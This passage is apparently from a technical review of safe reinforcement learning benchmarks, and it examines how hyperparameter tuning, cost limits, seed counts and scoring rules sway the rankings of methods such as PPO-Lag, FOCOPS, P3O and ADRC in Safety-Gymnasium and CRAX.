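If r is held at d, ṙ and r̈ vanish, leaving a PID rule with a proportional gain of k_p + ωk_d, an integral gain of ωk_p and a derivative gain of k_d + ω. Zhang and colleagues present this equivalence as a strength of their framework. It also means that one of their experiments tests the PID baseline's tuning. On Goal with the Racecar robot, they ran their method without the moving target, which makes it a PID controller whose gains adjust during training. The table shows the results with PPO, along with several values of k_p.

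| Multiplier rule | Training episodes over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 53.4 |
| PID baseline | 79% | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65% | 36.4 |
| ADRC, k_p = 1 | 70% | 39.9 |
| ADRC, k_p = 0.1 | 33% | 21.2 |
| ADRC, k_p = 0.01 | 20% | 15.4 |

Changing only the PID gains produced 40% of the full method's reduction in average cost relative to the PID baseline. Some of that may come from adjusting the gains during training, which fixed gains can't replicate. But some probably comes from the baseline's gains being poor for this task.

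The last three rows also weaken the claim that the method is robust to its settings. Lowering k_p from 1 to 0.01 cut the share of violating episodes from 70% to 20%, a larger change than switching from the PID baseline to ADRC. With k_p at 1, ADRC was only a little better than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues varied k_p, k_d and the speed of the moving target, but these comparisons show each baseline at only one setting.

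The typical improvement is also much smaller than 74%. Averaged over the eight tasks with Car and Racecar, the share of violating episodes fell from 70% with PID to 46% with ADRC for PPO, and from 51% to 37% for TRPO. It hardly changed for DDPG and fell by about a tenth for TD3, a similar algorithm. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. The main text lists several results under Push with Car that the appendix lists under Goal with Car, with the plain and PID labels swapped for DDPG and TD3.

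On the same eight tasks, the PID version of PPO-Lag had almost the same share of violating episodes as the plain version (70% against 71%). Stooke and colleagues, however, had found a clear benefit from proportional control on every task they tried. The results most likely differ because of the controller gains and the tasks, since the update rule is essentially the same.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on average cost even when many of its episodes exceed the limit. On the Hopper velocity task, the PID versions had average costs of about 24 during training, just within the limit of 25, and about 40% of their episodes were over it. ADRC reduced the average cost to 17 with PPO and 12 with TRPO, but reward fell by 15% and 25% respectively. A lower cost limit would probably have reduced the PID baseline's cost and reward too.

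### PPO's own settings in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues took CRAX's default settings from Brax, a simulator whose developers had tuned them for unconstrained running and walking. P3O and FOCOPS ranked highest in the main comparison, which used these defaults. The team then varied one setting at a time on the first level of three tasks, with three seeds per value. The sweep of PPO's own settings covered the learning rate, the clip range, the discount factor, the smoothing of advantage estimates and the entropy bonus, a small reward for random actions that encourages exploration. For PPO-Lag alone, testing the eleven listed values took 99 runs and about 30 billion steps, nearly three times as many steps as the whole Safety Gym study of 2019.

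The table gives PPO-Lag's reward and cost after 300 million steps, with FOCOPS at its base settings for comparison.

| Settings | Point Goal | Point Push | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, base settings | 33.9 / 23.8 | 25.3 / 24.6 | 38.0 / 25.6 |
| Clip range 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 37.2 / 24.9 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 108.7 / 24.3 |
| Entropy bonus 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 36.4 / 24.9 | 70.1 / 25.0 | 117.3 / 24.3 |
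| Learning rate doubled | 34.9 / 24.8 | 51.4 / 25.1 | 82.3 / 24.4 |
| No entropy bonus | 31.8 / 23.3 | 4.7 / 24.6 | 11.8 / 32.0 |
| FOCOPS, base settings | 36.8 / 24.8 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 112.9 / 24.3 |

On Point Push, lowering the clip range more than tripled PPO-Lag's reward, taking it from half of FOCOPS's to well above it. The PID version and P3O, which also use PPO's clipping, also rose to between 81 and 82. Across all the PPO settings in the sweep, the multiplier enforced the limit on this task, keeping PPO-Lag's cost between 24.6 and 25.1, while its reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 depending on the settings.

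The multiplier's settings mattered less. In a second sweep, with 500 million steps per run, PPO-Lag's reward ranged from 24 to 39 on Point Push and from 41 to 57 on the robot arm as its multiplier learning rate varied tenfold. On Point Goal, the reward changed by about 1%. For the PID version, changing a gain altered the reward by at most a factor of two, on the robot arm. Some of this variation is noise. On Point Push, the PID version's base gains gave the worst reward, and both higher and lower gains did better, which would be odd if the effect were real.

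The robot arm result is especially uncertain because of noise. At the base settings, PPO-Lag earned a reward of 38 on that task in the first sweep, 57 in the second, and 100 in the main results, which used ten seeds. Longer training may explain part of the rise, but the apparent tripling from a lower clip range could shrink to very little with more seeds. On Point Push, the three base results were 25, 32 and 27, so a reward of 81 is far above all three.

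FOCOPS doesn't use clipping, so a clip range of 0.3 hurt its rivals but not FOCOPS itself. Five of its six wins in the main ranking came on these three tasks, including all three levels of Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues did not rerun the ranking with a lower clip range, and their sweep covers only the first level, so the harder levels might have turned out differently. At least on the first level of Push, FOCOPS won because of the settings rather than a lasting advantage over PPO-Lag.

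FOCOPS also benefits from tuning. Reducing the weight on its KL term raised its reward on Point Push from 53 to 71 in the longer sweep. That is still below PPO-Lag's 81, though tuning FOCOPS's other settings as well might have closed the gap.

Giving every method the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because a shared value that looks neutral can still favor one method. On Point Push, raising the entropy bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lag's reward from 25 to 70 and reduced FOCOPS's from 50 to 29. FOCOPS therefore earns twice as much as PPO-Lag at the lower value but less than half as much at the higher one.

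The unconstrained PPO used to normalise returns has the same weakness. In the main results, it used a clip range of 0.3 and reached a return of 64.5 on Point Push, with a cost of 228. The tuned PPO-Lag reached a higher return while staying within the cost limit.

### Steps per update

In *Safety First*, a smaller study from Carleton College, Bradie, Haas and colleagues used OmniSafe to train PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and several variants on the second level of Goal with Car and on the Humanoid velocity task, changing one setting at a time. The number of steps the agent takes between updates had the most influence, and raising it greatly improved the safe algorithms.

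The starting value explains much of the effect of tuning. Bradie and colleagues began with 1,024 steps per update, and an episode lasts up to 1,000. Each update to λ on the Goal task therefore used about one episode, although the layout and cost change every episode. With 20,000 steps, each update would average about 20 episodes. On Goal with Car, the constrained agents at the original setting earned little or negative reward and still exceeded the cost limit of 25.

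This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, since most of the initial experiments used a single seed. But the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to a kind of failure that did not occur in CRAX's sweep. Only two of Tomilin and colleagues' 42 PPO-Lag results have a cost above 26. CRAX collects experience from 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel and trains for hundreds of millions of steps, so the multiplier has good data and plenty of time to adjust. If a paper's PPO-Lag baseline finishes at twice the cost limit, small batches, short training or a bug are more likely causes than a poor clip range.

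### How large a gain has to be

No experiment establishes in general how large a lead in reward must be before undertuning becomes an unlikely explanation, but the sweeps suggest rough thresholds. On a hard task, a new method needs more than about three times the reward of a PPO-Lag baseline at default settings, because changing the clip range alone made about that much difference on Point Push. If the team has tuned the baseline's PPO settings but not its multiplier settings, more than about twice the reward would be enough. If both methods have had an equal search over both groups of settings, any lead clearly larger than the variation between seeds deserves to be taken seriously.

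On an easy task, a method can beat the baseline by a much smaller margin and still be convincing. No setting in the CRAX sweep raised PPO-Lag's reward on Point Goal by more than 10%, so a method that beat it there by 50% would probably have a real advantage. But a reader can't tell which kind of task a new benchmark contains until somebody has run a sweep on it.

Most of the reward gains in the rival papers fall below these thresholds, including FOCOPS's 52% lead on Ant Circle and SB-TRPO's 2.7-fold lead in safe reward on Swimmer. This doesn't prove that tuning caused the gains. The thresholds come from only three tasks in one simulator, so any of these leads could remain after a careful sweep.

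FOCOPS's nearly tenfold lead on Humanoid is well above the thresholds, but switching libraries alone changed PPO-Lag's return on a Humanoid task by about the same factor.

The best evidence of how much tuning affects violations during training is ADRC's own sweep, in which changing one constant changed the share of violating episodes by a factor of 3.4. If a method cuts violations by less than about 70% against a single PID setting, then better-tuned PID gains might achieve the same reduction. ADRC's best reduction, 74%, is slightly above that threshold, and its average reduction is far below it.

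A team with little computing power could start with the clip range. Testing two more values for PPO-Lag on the SB-TRPO paper's seven tasks, with five seeds each, would take 70 runs and 1.4 billion steps, less than a fifth of the original comparison.

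## Whether cost limits, seeds and scoring rules decide the ranking

Even with correct code and equal tuning, a benchmark's ranking can depend on how much cost its designers allow, how many times they repeat each run and how they score the results. The usual choices on these suites are a cost limit of 25, three to ten seeds and a pass-or-fail verdict on cost. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in the 2019 results is large enough that their order would stay the same under most other choices, but many smaller gaps are not.

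### How strict a limit of 25 is

The same limit requires very different reductions in cost from task to task. In the first-level navigation results that Ji and colleagues report for the Doggo robot, unconstrained PPO's cost is 1.3 times the limit on Push and 33 times the limit on Circle, so a constrained agent has to remove about a quarter of that cost on Push and 97% of it on Circle. On the first level of two CRAX tasks, the humanoid under a low ceiling and the walker on a path with hazards, PPO ends within the limit even though it ignores cost. Those two tasks compare how well the methods learn to walk and barely test how they handle a constraint.

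Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag in CRAX with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each limit in every environment, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. They varied the limit only for PPO-Lag, so the experiment can't show whether another method would overtake it at 15 or 35.

### Return against cost

The most detailed study of cost limits covers only Lagrangian methods. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues first tested four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the Point robot in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added four velocity tasks. On each of the eight tasks, they trained PPO-Lag with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and ten seeds per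 multiplier, for 2,000 runs in total. Another 480 runs compare the ordinary gradient update of the multiplier λ, a PID update and the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits per task.

Each fixed multiplier produces agents with a certain average return and cost. Plotting return against cost for all 25 values approximates the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs at which no other policy earns more reward for the same cost or less. The slope of the frontier is the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would buy. It is also closely related to the multiplier. A policy that maximises R − λC can't gain by moving a little way along the frontier in either direction, so at that point:

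dR/dC = λ

A high λ therefore corresponds to a steep part of the curve, where cost is low and allowing slightly more of it would increase reward a lot. In the revised study, λ matches the slope only up to a scaling factor because training rescales the cost gradient.

The table shows the fixed multiplier that Spoor and colleagues found best at each limit. The second limit is 10 for navigation and 400 for the velocity tasks.

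| Task | Best λ at a limit of 25 | Best λ at the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, Point | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Goal, Point | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button, Point | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push, Point | 0.73 | 2.24 |
| Hopper velocity | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d velocity | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant velocity | 1.28 | 0.61 |

Even with rescaled gradients, the best λ at a limit of 25 differs about sixfold between Push and Button. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 doubles the best λ on Goal and triples it on Push. On Hopper, a limit of 400 is so loose that the best λ is almost zero. A fixed penalty that suits one limit would be badly wrong at another, which is a good argument for adjusting the multiplier automatically.

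On the first level of Goal with Point, PPO-Lag with the gradient update earned a return of 6.62 at a cost limit of 10 and 22.83 at a limit of 25, an increase of about 1.1 for each extra unit of permitted cost. At that rate, a method that settled at a cost of 20 when the limit was 25 would earn over 5 points less than if it had reached the limit, a loss of nearly a quarter. A ranking by return therefore partly measures how closely each method keeps its cost to the limit, as well as how well its agents navigate.

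In the first version of the study, which did not rescale the gradients, return rose almost linearly with cost. A straight frontier has one slope, so no fixed λ could reliably hold the agent at a cost of 25. A λ slightly below the slope would send the agent to the high-cost end of the line, and one slightly above would send it to the low-cost end. An adjustable multiplier can move back and forth around the slope, which may help explain why the gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues give a different explanation, that a fixed penalty restricts the agent from the start, whereas the adjustable one started near zero, so the agent could learn the task first and correct its cost afterwards.

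Frontiers would also be a good way to compare algorithms. A method whose frontier lies above another's at every cost is better whatever the limit, but if the frontiers cross, which method is better depends on the limit. Spoor and colleagues made one such comparison, on Circle, and found that PPO-Lag had a better trade-off than the Lagrangian version of SAC. They call this result preliminary because SAC had only five seeds. They drew no frontier for CPO, FOCOPS or P3O, so we can't tell from their study whether a limit of 25 favours Lagrangian methods over those three.

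### One PID setting

No update rule was best throughout the revised study, so PID control is not automatically an improvement. But the study is weak evidence against PID control itself, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting. Their proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, which is 1,000 and 100 times smaller, respectively, than SafePO's defaults.

Gains this small can build up a penalty very slowly. If an agent stays 25 above the limit, the integral term adds 2.5 to λ over 1,000 updates, or 20 million steps. In the first version of the study, the PID agents never reached the limit on Goal, and small gains are a likely reason. SafePO's PID agents, whose gains may have been too high, failed on many navigation tasks. Neither comparison included the wide range of gains in between.

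### How many seeds are enough

Runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce quite different agents, so an average over a few seeds may be far from the average over many. Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on the first level of every CRAX task and calculated how the 95% confidence interval for the final score narrowed as they added seeds. The distance from the average to either end of the interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures combine reward and cost across all methods and tasks.

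With ten seeds, the half-width fell to about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but it was still around 30% on Point Push and the spider and walker tasks. Runs on these harder tasks occasionally fail to learn a useful policy, and one failure changes the average a lot.

Results from a few seeds can also be unreliable without any visible sign of it. On Point Push and the robot arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

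If the CRAX intervals are ordinary t intervals, half-widths of 40% at three seeds and 22% at five both imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 17% of the average score. The table uses this value to estimate roughly how far apart two methods' scores must be for a standard 95% test to separate them. The last column assumes that errors on different tasks are independent.

| Seeds per method | Difference needed on one task | Difference needed in an average over 20 tasks |
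|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 4% |

By this standard, three seeds are enough to support the main conclusion of the 2019 Safety Gym study. Ray and colleagues averaged each method's score over 18 environments, or 54 runs, and CPO's violation was more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method. TRPO-Lag's return was more than a third higher than PPO-Lag's, a smaller difference but probably still too large to be chance.

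Results on single tasks are much less reliable. On the first level of Goal with Point, Ji and colleagues report a return of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87 for TRPO-Lag, compared with 20.52 and 27.44 for CPO. The returns differ by 8% and the costs by 20%, so three seeds could not separate the methods on either measure, yet TRPO-Lag counts as the winner. Averaged over all 20 first-level navigation tasks, the two methods differ by about 4% in return and 7% in cost, which is also within the noise for three seeds. Ji and colleagues say the results in their comparison of code libraries are "over 3 seeds", which could mean exactly three or more.

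The clip-range result from CRAX's tuning sweep is also uncertain, because it used three seeds on Point Push, one of the two tasks where three seeds gave false confidence. It probably holds, though, because the PID version and P3O, trained separately, rose to almost the same reward as PPO-Lag, and all three are unlikely to have done so by chance.

These thresholds are only a guide, because the variation between seeds could be larger or smaller in Safety-Gymnasium's much shorter runs. A percentage of the average also exaggerates the interval when the average is close to zero. On the spider task, where some methods earned almost nothing, the half-width with two seeds was 382% of the average.

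Seed count mattered less in a small experiment on offline safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn from stored data. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares results for the method it introduces on Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with three seeds and with six, and finds mostly the same trends. But the six seeds include the original three, so the two averages share data. Learning from stored data also removes the randomness of exploration, so the result is weak evidence about PPO-Lag or CPO, which explore during training.

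### Near misses

Under a pass-or-fail rule, a tiny difference in cost can completely change the ranking. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, the PPO-Lag agents that earned 22.83 on Goal at a limit of 25 had a cost of 25.52 ± 0.56. The limit is within that range, but the average cost is above the limit, so the result counts as a failure. The other two update rules also fail, so the task has no winner. At 1.1 points of return per unit of cost, the excess of 0.52 corresponds to about 0.6 points, less than 3% of the return.

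Ray and colleagues would probably have considered the same excess acceptable in 2019. If unconstrained PPO has a cost of 48 on this task, as in Safety-Gymnasium, a cost of 25.52 gives a normalised violation of about 0.02. The Lagrangian methods averaged about the same violation in the 2019 study, which concluded that they "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". Safety-Gymnasium's tables would mark an excess of this size on any single task as a violation.

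A method that works as intended ends with a cost close to the limit, so near misses are common. Of the 160 first-level navigation results in the main Safety-Gymnasium comparison, 18 have a cost within 10% of the limit, ten above it and eight below. Allowing a 10% tolerance, so that any cost up to 27.5 passes, would change the winner on three of the 19 tasks with a winner, and on four of 24 in CRAX. The table gives reward followed by cost.

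| Task | Winner at 25 | Winner at 27.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium Circle, Ant | CUP, 56.8 / 20.5 | TRPO-Lag, 61.0 / 26.3 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Goal, Car | RCPO, 18.5 / 21.5 | TRPO-Lag, 27.5 / 27.3 |
| Safety-Gymnasium Goal, Point | TRPO-Lag, 19.0 / 22.9 | CPO, 20.5 / 27.4 |
| CRAX Point Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lag, 34.3 / 24.9 | FOCOPS, 37.2 / 25.1 |
| CRAX Point Goal, level 3 | P3O, 56.0 / 23.5 | FOCOPS, 63.6 / 26.6 |
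| CRAX robot arm, level 3 | FOCOPS, 125.4 / 24.2 | CRPO, 140.0 / 25.0 |
| CRAX Point Circle, level 3 | FOCOPS, 57.7 / 24.0 | CRPO, 67.4 / 25.3 |

In Safety-Gymnasium, TRPO-Lag would lead alone with five wins, instead of sharing the lead with PPO-Lag and RCPO at four each. In CRAX, P3O's lead over FOCOPS would shrink from two wins to one, CRPO would rise from three wins to five, and PPO-Lag would fall from two to one.

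The strict rule is defensible, because anyone who sets a limit of 25 presumably wants agents that meet it. A tolerance only moves the cutoff, and P3O's cost on the last task in the table is 27.5, exactly at the new one. But if the limit is a hard requirement, it would make more sense to train the agents with a lower limit, such as 22, and judge them at 25. The large comparisons use the same limit for training and evaluation.

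A simpler improvement would be to report a confidence interval for each cost and call the result undecided when the interval contains the limit. On Point Goal in CRAX, PPO-Lag passed and FOCOPS failed because of a difference of 0.2 in cost. If that result were called undecided, readers could focus on FOCOPS's 8% lead in reward, which is more informative.

### Dividing by PPO's reward

Normalised return relies on unconstrained PPO having learned the task well, which it had not done on the first level of Push with Point in Safety-Gymnasium. PPO earned 0.82, so RCPO's 4.35 became a normalised return of 5.30, the highest in the navigation results by a wide margin. RCPO's agents may well have pushed the box better than the other algorithms' agents, but this score mainly reflects PPO's failure. It adds about as much to an average over 20 tasks as matching PPO on five of them.

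That one number alone reverses the order of the three methods with the highest average returns. The table also gives the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. None of the table's three rows includes cost.

| Normalised return in first-level navigation | RCPO | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 tasks | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
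| Average without Push, Point | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Interquartile mean over 20 tasks | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

PPO-Lag also gains on CUP when the task is left out. CUP's average return is higher than PPO-Lag's with the task included (0.41 to 0.36) but slightly lower without it (0.31 to 0.32).

The other Push tasks have the same weakness in a milder form. PPO's raw reward on them was between 0.46 and 1.13, compared with at least 8 on every other first-level navigation task. An extra 0.1 in raw reward raises the normalised return by 0.22 on Push with the ant, but by only 0.004 on Goal with Point. Small differences in how far a robot pushes a box therefore affect the normalised return more than large differences in navigation.

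A lucky seed could explain part of RCPO's result. If two of three runs earned about 1 and the third earned 11, the average would be close to 4.35. Ji and colleagues give only averages in these tables, so readers can't check whether this happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends reporting uncertainty partly for this reason. It cites Agarwal and colleagues, who argued that average scores from a few seeds can mislead and proposed the interquartile mean as a more robust summary.

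PPO's reward can also be too high to be a useful reference for normalizing scores. When safety requires giving up a lot of reward, an agent that ignores cost gets far more reward than any safe agent could, and dividing by its reward pushes the scores of all the safe methods towards zero. For this reason, Tomilin and colleagues leave PPO out of the reference when they measure how quickly each method learns, and divide by the best final reward among the constrained methods instead. That keeps the scores readable, but adding one strong method to the comparison would lower every other method's score. Printing the raw rewards for each task beside any average would let readers spot both problems.

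### What final scores leave out

To measure safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues calculate the cumulative violation, which resembles the total violation that Stooke and colleagues used but is scaled by the limit and the length of training. If C(t) is the episode cost after t steps, d is the limit and training lasts T steps, it is:

cumulative violation = (1 / (d·T)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

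A cumulative violation of 0.5 means the cost exceeded the limit by an average of half the limit over the whole run. With a limit of 25, Safety Gym's cost rate is the same for a run that stays at a cost of 25 and one that spends half its time at 0 and half at 50, but the first has a cumulative violation of 0 and the second has 0.5. However, the cost rate is lower for a method that stays well below the limit than for one that stays just under it, while the cumulative violation is 0 for both.

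The clearest example is the humanoid running under CRAX's easiest speed limit. PPO-Lag, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS all finished within the cost limit of 25, with final costs between 3 and 20. All but FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, and FOCOPS stayed within it only because its humanoid barely learned to run. P3O finished at 19.3, but its average excess over the whole run was more than 25. Over 500 million training steps, with episodes of up to 2,000 steps, P3O broke the speed limit on more than six million steps beyond what the cost limit allowed.

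Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed as the average reward over training divided by the best final reward, so a method that reaches that reward early scores close to 1. P3O averaged 0.59, PPO-Lag 0.51 and the PID version 0.48. Someone training a robot in simulation might choose P3O for its speed, but would have good reason to choose the PID version for a physical robot because its violations are smaller.

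Whether a method stays within the cost limit depends as much on the task as on the method. None of the four methods ever exceeded the limit on the low-ceiling and hazard-path tasks. All four exceeded it noticeably on Point Push and Point Circle, because the agent has to learn which actions are unsafe before it can avoid them.

The first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues used a different measure of training safety: the share of steps spent above the limit after the cost had first fallen to 25. It paired this with the best return the agent reached while its cost was below the limit.

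| Task (Point robot) | Gradient update: best return / share over limit | PID update: best return / share over limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 / 44.7% | 47.82 / 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 / 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 / 24.4% | 4.17 / 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 / 20.8% | 3.63 / 2.2% |

PID control made a large difference to the violation score on Circle and Push, but a negligible one on Button. The score leaves out the period before an agent first meets the cost limit, which is often the most dangerous part of training. On Goal, the PID agents never met the limit, so they have no violation score. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each violation, so a cost of 26 counts as much as a cost of 200.

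Spoor and colleagues question whether training violations should be the main concern for Lagrangian methods, since these methods approach the cost limit over time and were never meant to enforce it at every step. On this view, a user should let the agent explore, save its policy regularly and deploy the best one. This is sensible advice for training in a simulator, but it doesn't help with the problem that led Ray and colleagues to build Safety Gym. They expected some systems to need training in the real world, where every violation does harm.

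Selecting saved policies also creates bias. When users pick the policy with the highest return among those with measured cost under 25, some of their picks will have qualified because of lucky measurements. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by choosing one saved policy per seed from ten-episode evaluations, then testing it on 1,000 episodes. With ten seeds, each method's score comes from 10,000 episodes. The paper reports interquartile means with confidence intervals, the share of episodes with no violation, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed.

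Figures like these would reveal rare disasters that an average cost conceals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes:

CVaR = E[C | C ≥ q]

Here q is a high percentile of the episode cost C. A policy with a cost of zero in nine of every ten episodes and 250 in the other passes the usual test, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 250, ten times that of a policy whose cost is 25 in every episode.
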